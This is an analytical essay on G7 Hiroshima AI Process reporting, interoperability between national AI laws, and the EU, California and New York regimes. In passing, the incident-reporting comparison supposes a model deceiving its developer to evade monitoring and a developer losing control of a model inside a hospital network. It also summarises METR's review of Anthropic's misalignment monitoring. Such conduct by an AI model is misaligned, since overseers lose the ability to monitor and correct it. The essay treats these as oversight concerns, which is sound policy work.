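# Is interoperability enough to govern frontier AI risks?

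## What is interoperability in AI governance, and what does the Hiroshima Process ask of companies?

Since 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU) has tried to govern advanced AI by keeping national rules compatible and inviting developers to report voluntarily on how they manage risk. It does this mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs the reporting. Critics argue that the gravest risks require stronger measures, such as binding international rules, control over computing power or an international agency.

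Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them. GPT-4 was frontier AI when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, but it no longer is. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

Engineers call separate computer systems interoperable when they can exchange data. Onikepe (2024) observes in *Interoperability in AI Governance* that policymakers have applied the term to rules without agreeing on what it means there. Onikepe cites a definition from the Policy Network on AI, a UN-linked expert group, that covers tools and mechanisms, the activities of the various parties, and agreed ways to communicate and cooperate. Almost any contact between two regulators would meet that definition. It is more useful to define interoperability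 narrowly, as compatibility between different national rules, so that work done to satisfy one country's rules can be understood or accepted under another's.

Suppose one country requires a developer to test each new model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers and to publish a summary. A second country requires the same tests plus a set on cyberattacks, with the results sent to a regulator before release. If the two regimes are interoperable, the developer can run one set of tests, write one risk assessment covering both subjects, publish a summary in the first country and file the full assessment with the regulator in the second. The two laws still differ, whereas harmonisation would mean that both countries adopt the same law.

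Something close to this already happens. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document in which the company explains how its safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's view that one document fits both doesn't mean that the two regulators agree.

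### Compatible, binding, verified

People who argue about interoperability often conflate three questions: whether different countries' rules are compatible, whether those rules are legally binding, and whether anyone other than the reporting party verifies compliance.

Whether rules are compatible, whether they are binding, and whether outsiders check what companies do are separate questions. California and the EU have binding rules that are compatible enough for OpenAI to address them in one text. The Hiroshima Process is compatible with nearly everything but is not binding. A legislature can require companies to publish safety policies without sending anyone to check compliance. A company can also allow outside testing without being legally required to, as OpenAI did in August 2024 when it signed voluntary agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes on testing its models.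 Rules can become compatible without negotiation through the "Brussels effect", in which companies may apply EU rules worldwide or other governments may copy them.

So a critic who calls interoperability too weak may be objecting to voluntary rules or to the absence of checks. Governments could make the rules binding or add checks while keeping them compatible. A defender who shows that national rules are compatible also hasn't yet shown that they restrain anyone.

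### From a summit paragraph to a questionnaire

The aim of interoperability first appeared on 30 April 2023, in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023). Digital ministers stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" but accepted that policy instruments might vary between members. The leaders repeated this almost word for word in their 20 May communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), and told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year.

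Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, analysed these texts in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. Habuka's main point was that the G7 had not tried to harmonise anything. The EU and Canada were then promoting comprehensive binding laws, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors, but all of them could agree on interoperability as an aim. Habuka was somewhat hopeful about technical standards, which let countries with different laws assess the same system by the same criteria, but warned that companies would still face inconsistent demands unless each country also tied its own rules to those standards.

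The leaders hardly addressed catastrophic risk at this stage. They suggested governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics, but did not list weapons or loss of control.

The G7 published the Code of Conduct on 30 October 2023. That day, its leaders also instructed ministers to finish a wider package by the end of the year (G7, 2023). The ministers endorsed the package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. It contains guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the more detailed Code, which is for developers.

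The G7 promised in the Code to propose monitoring tools. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), traces what followed. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to mechanisms for monitoring voluntary use of the Code, with the OECD's support. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, piloted it that summer and launched it as the Reporting Framework in February 2025. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, when, according to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had already pledged to fill it in.

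Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima Process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in it in January 2026. By August it had 69 countries plus the EU, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. Membership is broad for an initiative of seven governments, but members only have to endorse the spirit of the process.

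The G7's concerns have moved closer to those of the critics. Akinai reports that at a ministerial meeting in October 2026, the French chair issued a statement on frontier models that named loss of control, malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as concerns. The chair listed the Reporting Framework among the existing tools governments could use, and raised the option of a dedicated high-level group but did not announce one.

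### What the Code contains

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* runs to eight pages and offers what the G7 calls "voluntary guidance". In shortened form, its 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
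3. Report publicly on what systems can do, their limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, apply and disclose risk management policies.
6. Invest in security, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarks, where technically feasible.
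8. Prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 covers catastrophic risk, though the word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Code. The G7 lists ways AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development", referring to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and the chance that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The closest item to loss of control is the risk of models "making copies of themselves".

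The Hiroshima Process's list of risks was serious for 2023, but the commitment attached to it is weaker, since organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The list also includes bias, privacy and disinformation, and it does not rank the risks.

### One action, from the Code to a published report

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, turned the 11 actions into 39 questions under seven themes.

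| Theme | Questions in version 1 | Actions of the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
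| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

In Action 1, for example, the G7 calls for testing and mitigation so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but it does not define "unreasonable". In the first question of version 1, the OECD asks how a company defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks", so each company supplies its own definition.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that grades models by dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model graded "High", or further develop one graded "Critical", until it has sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also says it sorts risks into acceptable ones, ones that need mitigation, and unacceptable ones that call for redesign, escalation or avoidance.

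Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of its website. Bogen and colleagues count 10 pages in its whole report, compared with 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. The missing material may well be on the website, so the report's length is not evidence that Anthropic manages risk worse. But a reader who wants to compare Anthropic with another company has to collect that material, and a company can edit its web pages without filing a new report.

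The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* partly addresses this problem. It keeps the seven themes but combines tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it. On risk classification, a company can now tick a box to report that it sets capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD gives weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples, none of which it named in version 1. A follow-up, question 1A, covers the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless the company mitigates them. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision procedures instead.

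The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy and use tools such as other software. An organisation that builds or deploys agents reports whether it limits what they may do, whether people can approve or interrupt their actions, and whether it monitors and logs what they do. The possible answers include "Not currently implemented". Other items cover emergency controls and risks from interactions between agents.

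The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form takes only about three to four hours. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand".

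### What the mechanism lacks by design

No company has a legal duty to take part. The G7 asked organisations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. A report also does not discharge a company's duties elsewhere. The OECD warns on its list of published reports that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". For interoperability, this means that a Hiroshima report may help a regulator understand what a company does, and the company can reuse the text, but no regulator has to accept it.

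The only penalty is removal from the web page. The OECD may delist an organisation that comes from an ineligible country, misses the yearly deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its own report. A public delisting might slightly hurt a company that sells to cautious customers or governments, but it carries no fine and does not stop the company from training or selling models.

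The framework also has no inspector. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The threat to delist a company for false answers therefore depends on a journalist, a whistleblower or a national regulator discovering them. Bogen and colleagues, who generally favour the framework, think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies adopt sound risk management, though it can reveal which risks they take seriously.

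Finally, the G7 set no level of risk at which development must stop. The Code contains a prohibition of sorts on developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but no test for "substantial", just as there is none for "unreasonable". In the example above, the nearest thing to a stopping point is OpenAI's "Critical" grade, but OpenAI wrote that grade and judges when a model has reached it, and nothing in the Hiroshima Process prevents the company from changing it.

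## What have the Hiroshima Process's voluntary reports shown, and what do they leave out?

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 under version 2.0 of the questionnaire. They show that several leading developers are willing to describe their risk management publicly, and to do so again a year later. But the reports contain little evidence about whether the measures work, and some important developers have never filed a report.

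Studies of the first round give different totals because reports kept arriving. The OECD's dated list has 19 reports by 23 April 2025, and Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) started from those 19 in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. A 20th appeared on 28 May. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 in late November, and the Indian company Infosys filed the 25th on 29 December. The OECD says on its overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that its 2025 study analysed all 25, but the study came out in September, when there were only 20.

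### Who filed and who did not

The table shows which large developers of general-purpose models appear on the OECD's list.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
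| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | No | No |

In both 2025 and 2026, one American entry lacks a name. The table of submissions by Bogen and colleagues confirms that the 2025 entry is Google's, and the 2026 entry most likely is too.

Most of the other filers are far from the frontier. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed in both years. French organizations filed nine of the 31 reports that the OECD published on 2 October 2026, including one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro. France had no filers in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. So the rise from 25 reports to 35 is a very poor measure of how much of frontier AI the framework covers.

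Counting Google, 16 of the 25 first-round filers filed again. The other nine had all gone more than 12 months without a new report. Pledges have also been a poor guide to who will report. In May 2026 the OECD named at least 50 organisations that had promised a report, but only about 20 of them had one on the list six months later. Some of the others may just be late. The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but according to its *Inside AI risk management* (2026), it will now use any that arrive by 15 January 2027.

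Bogen and colleagues also note that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework reported in the first round. This is less serious than it sounds because the 17, which Ema and colleagues list, include the French testing laboratory LNE and the safety nonprofit SaferAI, neither of which builds frontier models. The important absences are Meta and Mistral, which both helped write the questions but have not yet answered them.

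Developers cannot file reports from China. The OECD's rules require an organisation to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works jointly with the OECD), or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. The rules do not address whether a Chinese company could file through a subsidiary elsewhere, and none has done so. This is a serious gap for a framework about advanced AI, since *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) names the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a leading general-purpose developer.

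The same rule excludes some of the Hiroshima Process's supporters. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries in the Friends Group whose organisations were ineligible, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 are EU members and may qualify because the EU adheres to the Recommendation. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to every Friends Group member, which would admit the Emirati developer G42 but not DeepSeek.

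An earlier voluntary scheme, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a wider reach. Sixteen companies, including G42, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Many published frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found only three developers that commit to disclosing their risk assessments publicly on an ongoing basis.

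### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues, mostly from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the broadest study of the first round in January 2026. They read all 24 reports then available, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results do not represent opinion in the AI field as a whole. Even in this presumably interested group, about half knew of the framework but did not know it in detail.

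Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all three donate to Brookings. One of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings, and the study is still fairly critical of the big developers.

Its main criticism is that readers cannot easily compare the reports, which run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI.

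A more serious problem for anyone worried about catastrophic risk is that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are piloting. They also gave few numbers. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. If a company writes that it red-teams its models to see whether they will help with biological weapons, a reader would want to know how often the testers got past the safeguards and whether the company fixed what they found. From most of these reports, a reader can learn only that the company does such testing, or perhaps plans to.

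Bogen and colleagues blame the questions for part of this. Many took the yes-or-no form "Does your organization do X?", and companies answered them that way. But the developers under the most scrutiny, which also had the most staff to write answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own policy documents instead. Telecoms and IT companies described ethics committees and legal review thoroughly but said little about frontier risks.

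The study also found that filling in the form helped organisations sort out who was responsible for what, find gaps in their policies and get departments to agree on terms. Business customers can use the reports to question a supplier about its risk controls. The open format let very different organisations take part, from model developers to firms with fewer than ten employees.

Ema and colleagues heard much the same when they interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 filers, seven Japanese companies and four American ones, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Many said that preparing the report had improved coordination inside the company, though some had mostly rearranged information that was already public. Their intended readers ranged from international bodies and regulators to business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. This explains some of the variation that Bogen and colleagues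 complain about, since a report for engineers at a client firm will differ from one for students considering applying for a job. Interviewees also found some questions hard to interpret and did not know how much detail to give.

These accounts come from people who chose to join the process and, in most cases, wrote the document they are describing. The accounts are decent evidence that the exercise is useful inside a company, but they can't show that it made any model safer.

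The OECD's own study of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, was more upbeat. It found many organisations developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and mitigate risk, according to Zawya's press notice, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). It also found that watermarks and other technical means of tracing AI-generated content remained limited outside some large firms, according to the same notice. The OECD does not verify what organisations submit, so the finding about sophistication describes the methods they reported.

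Scoring such reports could make them more useful. Ema and colleagues tested this idea in June 2025 by presenting criteria and a sample ranking at a Tokyo meeting of companies, officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues agreed with them, arguing that crude rankings would discourage companies from taking part and ignore differences between industries and cultures. They would rather treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to other mechanisms.

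A voluntary scheme can lose members if it embarrasses them, but Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. They add that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if readers can't tell that its practices are better. Without some way to compare reports, the framework mostly rewards companies for filing one.

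### What version 2.0 fixed

Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing structured questions with open ones, tailoring questions to an organisation's role, adding quantitative measures, and giving examples of good answers. They wanted companies to separate existing measures from planned ones and to state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who did the audit and what it found. They also suggested that governments consider the reports when buying AI, and that companies update their reports after a major incident or a jump in capability.

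Version 2.0, which the OECD launched four months later, goes some way towards this. It gives model developers, application providers and deployers questions suited to their roles, which should end much of the confusion over whose viewpoint to take. Its tick-boxes also let readers count practices across organisations.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) draws on reports from 31 organisations, submitted between June and September 2026. Of these, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and the other six report none. Sixteen of the 26 describe how they cover agents in risk management over a system's lifecycle.

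Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model, its tools, data and memory, the other systems it connects to and the setting in which it works. For agents, this is the assessment that matters, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage once it has access to a payment system or a company's servers. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, which checks what each AI tool could reach and do without human action, so the practice does not require a large safety team. However, these counts give a small deployer the same weight as OpenAI, so a reader who wants to know about frontier developers still has to read their reports individually.

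Saeri and colleagues, a group mainly at MIT, welcome the redesign but see a large gap in it. The OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face, or which of their measures address each risk. Some answer options mention particular risk areas, and in one question it invites organisations to describe uses of their systems that could pose intolerable risk. But a company could still complete the form by describing its process in general terms, without naming any of its own risks.

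Their research on other company documents suggests that this danger is real. They examined annual reports, AI policies and similar publications from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Hiroshima reports where they found them. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The sample did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment, because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Still, the result suggests that large companies, when free to choose, write about familiar risks and leave out less familiar ones.

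The redesign also does not address the shortage of results. A ticked box for red teaming means that a company says it does red teaming, and the OECD still does not check the claim.

### What an outside reviewer saw

Anthropic's Risk Report on its own models, completed in August 2026, gives some indication of how much a public self-description can leave out, although it was not a Hiroshima report. It has an internal version and a shorter public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. But material missing from the public version led them to think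 that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, which is still Anthropic's description of itself, though a franker one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it made no redactions. One document from one company also proves nothing about the accuracy of anyone's Hiroshima report. It does illustrate that a public account can make safeguards look better than they are through omissions alone. A Hiroshima report is more exposed to this problem, since it is usually more general and no outside reviewer like METR reads the unpublished version.

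For a second review, Anthropic gave METR much fuller access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the Hiroshima framework, the company alone decides whether its models have crossed such a threshold. The Hiroshima Process did not require these reviews, but Anthropic agreed to them, so voluntary governance can include outside checks.

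### Is it fair to ask more of a learning tool?

Defenders of the framework can reply that these criticisms miss its purpose. The OECD set it up so that organisations could learn from one another and outsiders could compare them, not to enforce rules. Bogen and colleagues similarly explain that the first reports were so general because the OECD had designed the form to document approaches, not to assess how well they worked. An organisation that feared punishment for its answers might also write more guardedly, or not report at all.

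Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, add in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that the reports complement EU law. In CeSIA's comparison, 80% of the version 2.0 questions address topics that EU rules also cover, and 58% of those questions, a little under half of the whole form, align strongly or partially with the EU requirement. A company that has already gathered evidence for EU regulators can reuse much of it in its voluntary report and so make it public.

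This is a good answer to the complaint that the framework has no fines or inspectors, since a questionnaire for sharing good practice doesn't need them. It doesn't answer the other complaints, because learning and comparison also depend on the missing information. Companies cannot learn from Meta's or DeepSeek's practices if neither files a report. A customer cannot compare two developers' safeguards against cyberattacks if one doesn't disclose its own. Companies also need published results to know which practices are good enough to copy.

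But if the framework exists for learning, governments cannot cite a full list of reports as evidence that companies have the risks under control.

Saeri and colleagues are more hopeful about where voluntary reporting might lead. Companies' early climate disclosures were just as patchy, but researchers could measure them and regulators could standardise them, and some governments eventually made reporting compulsory. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But that cut followed a legal duty, and companies could measure their emissions in tonnes.

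## Can compatible national laws do the job, or will one power's rules prevail?

The G7 left each member to regulate AI through its own laws, which the Code of Conduct was meant to keep compatible. This arrangement works if governments pass those laws and the laws impose roughly the same requirements. A rival view is that coordination is unnecessary because companies and governments will end up following the rules of the power with the largest regulated market, presumably the EU.

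### The case for different but compatible laws

Habuka and Socol de la Osa start from a split within the G7, in which the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive laws and the other members did not. A single treaty would have required some governments to give up their approach to regulation.

Japan shows how the looser arrangement can work. Its government mainly wants to get AI into use and has been revising more than 10,000 rules that require "analog" compliance, such as paper documents or on-site inspections. To manage risk, it relies on its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. Ministries copied the G7's Hiroshima principles for advanced systems into these guidelines, so a company that follows the guidelines also follows the principles. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it contains no fines.

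Soft rules are also quick to write. The G7 went from a summit paragraph to a finished Code in under six months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU did not publish the final text until July 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models to a bill the Commission had designed for other things.

Incompatible rules also duplicate work. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so interoperable rules there would remove much of the duplication. For catastrophic risk, the wasted money probably matters less than the testers' wasted time. Few people can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If they have to repeat the same test in a slightly different format for each regulator, they have less time to look for problems that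 nobody has tested for yet.

Voluntary rules can also gain some force without legislation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that companies can write them into contracts, and that courts may consult them when deciding liability. A bank could require its AI supplier to follow the Code, for example. But companies and courts need specific rules to apply, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to add a glossary and standard formats for transparency and incident reports.

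Costa Rica has made a similar proposal at the United Nations, called "minimal viable interoperability". Countries would begin with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, then work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates. Mutual recognition would save developers the most work, but the G7 has not reached it. In May 2026 its ministers agreed only to keep discussing "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*.

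### What the overlap between G7 laws proves

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with the laws, bills and guidance of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as they stood in 2024, and found a "significant overlap". Risk management, transparency and security appear in nearly all of them, so no G7 government would have to reverse its policy to build the Code into its own rules.

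This is an overlap of principles. The comparison includes an American risk management guide, a "blueprint" for rights and a set of voluntary company commitments, alongside a European statute with fines. These can be compatible even though a developer is free to ignore the American texts but not the European one. The comparison also doesn't show that developers subject to any of these texts are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Showing that would require evidence about what developers do.

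The comparison was also out of date when the article came out in February 2025, because two of the instruments that were supposed to give the Code national force were gone. Canada's bill died that January, when Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI the same month.

The Hiroshima Process survived a change of government in Washington that a treaty might not have, and American officials still attend the G7's meetings on frontier AI. This gives some support to the case for interoperability, though it's easy for a country to stay in an arrangement that requires nothing of it.

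Another weakness matters more for catastrophic risk. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommend adding to the Code a list of typical risks, such as hallucinations, deepfakes, copyright, jobs, bias and privacy. Their examples don't include weapons or loss of control, although they do suggest borrowing the EU's category of models with "systemic risk". Governments could make their rules on all the listed subjects fully compatible and still leave the worst cases uncovered.

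### How EU rules could spread without an agreement

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", distinguishes between EU rules spreading abroad de facto, through companies, and de jure, through other governments. As Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, companies apply EU standards worldwide when that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. EU data protection law spread both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards globally, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

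According to Bradford, the de facto route requires a large market and a regulator with the capacity and inclination to set strict standards. The regulated activity must also be "inelastic", meaning that companies can't easily move it out of the regulator's reach, and "non-divisible", meaning that they can't cheaply separate their EU supply from the rest. The de jure route depends more on the EU's reputation as a regulator. Companies that already comply may also lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors.

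Frontier models only partly meet these conditions. The EU's market is large, and a developer cannot relocate its European customers, but it can do without them for a while. Meta did so in 2024, when it withheld a multimodal model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that uses its best model only inside its American offices may not be subject to the EU's rules for that model.

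Whether a company can limit its compliance to one market depends on what the rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If EU rules change how a company trains or tests a model, customers everywhere get the resulting model. But a company can easily vary its filters, release date and paperwork by region, and a confidential report to a regulator in Brussels doesn't inform anyone in Brazil.

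In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that both routes were likely for parts of the AI Act. They thought the de facto effect especially likely for large American companies selling what the Act calls "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. Market forces can't spread these rules until companies have to obey them.

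The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have extra duties for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who drafted its safety chapter on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, but the Act is binding whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

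### The EU as one experimenter among several

Crum doubts that the AI Act will become the world's standard. Crum prefers the "experimentalist" theory of Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which several jurisdictions face the same problem without knowing which tools will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to succeed. The EU influences the others and learns from them. Crum treats this theory and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum, so some EU influence is consistent with both.

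Crum's main reason is that AI regulators face risks nobody understands well, including existential ones, whereas data protection law built on long experience with privacy. The AI Act therefore prescribes procedures more than results and leaves much to be decided later. Crum also argues that companies may welcome regulation because it helps customers trust their products, and that the AI market need not become as concentrated as the internet economy. The point about concentration fits applications better than frontier models, which few companies can afford to train.

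Recent legislation mostly supports Crum. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require or expect developers to write safety frameworks that set out how they will identify and handle severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions of these frameworks in 2023, companies promised more of them at the Seoul summit in 2024, and legislators then turned the practice into law, so it did not originate in Brussels. New York also redrafted its act to follow California's more closely.

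But experimentalism depends on jurisdictions learning what worked, and the Hiroshima reports contain few results. Trial and error is also a poor way to manage a risk when the first serious error could be catastrophic.

### One developer under four regimes

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in February 2027. It sells the model in Europe, California and New York. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice and takes part in the Hiroshima Process.

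| Regime | What the public sees | What an authority receives | Deadline after a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model report, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
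| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Regular summaries of risk assessments for internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Registration and incident reports, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
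| Hiroshima Process | All answers to the questionnaire | The same answers, to the OECD | None | Removal from the OECD's list |

A developer can write one safety framework covering its risk thresholds, tests and safeguards, then publish it for California and New York, send it to the EU's AI Office and copy passages into its Hiroshima Process answers. OpenAI, for example, has a combined framework for California and the EU.

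The model report is harder to share. The AI Office needs enough detail to judge the quality of the developer's tests, and some of that detail would help an attacker. California lets developers redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. So the developer will probably keep a full version for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public, and the Hiroshima report will draw on the shorter one.

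Incident reporting causes the most trouble. Suppose the developer loses control of the model inside a hospital network and a patient dies. New York allows 72 hours to report it. The EU's Code allows ten days for a death, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days unless more people are in immediate danger. The developer could meet every deadline by sending all three authorities the same report within the shortest one. The EU would still require updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

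The regimes also disagree about what counts as an incident, which is harder to reconcile than their deadlines. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the EU's Code calls for a report within five days, but California's SB 53 covers theft of weights only when it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires a report even if no harm has followed. The EU's definition depends mainly on harm or a serious security breach, so the same event might not qualify there. Regulators would have to agree on which warning signs developers should report, because a common form alone would not resolve these differences.

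None of the four regimes accepts a filing under another as compliance. SB 53 allows a limited form of interoperability by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but it has no similar provision for foreign rules.

### The country that hosts the developers

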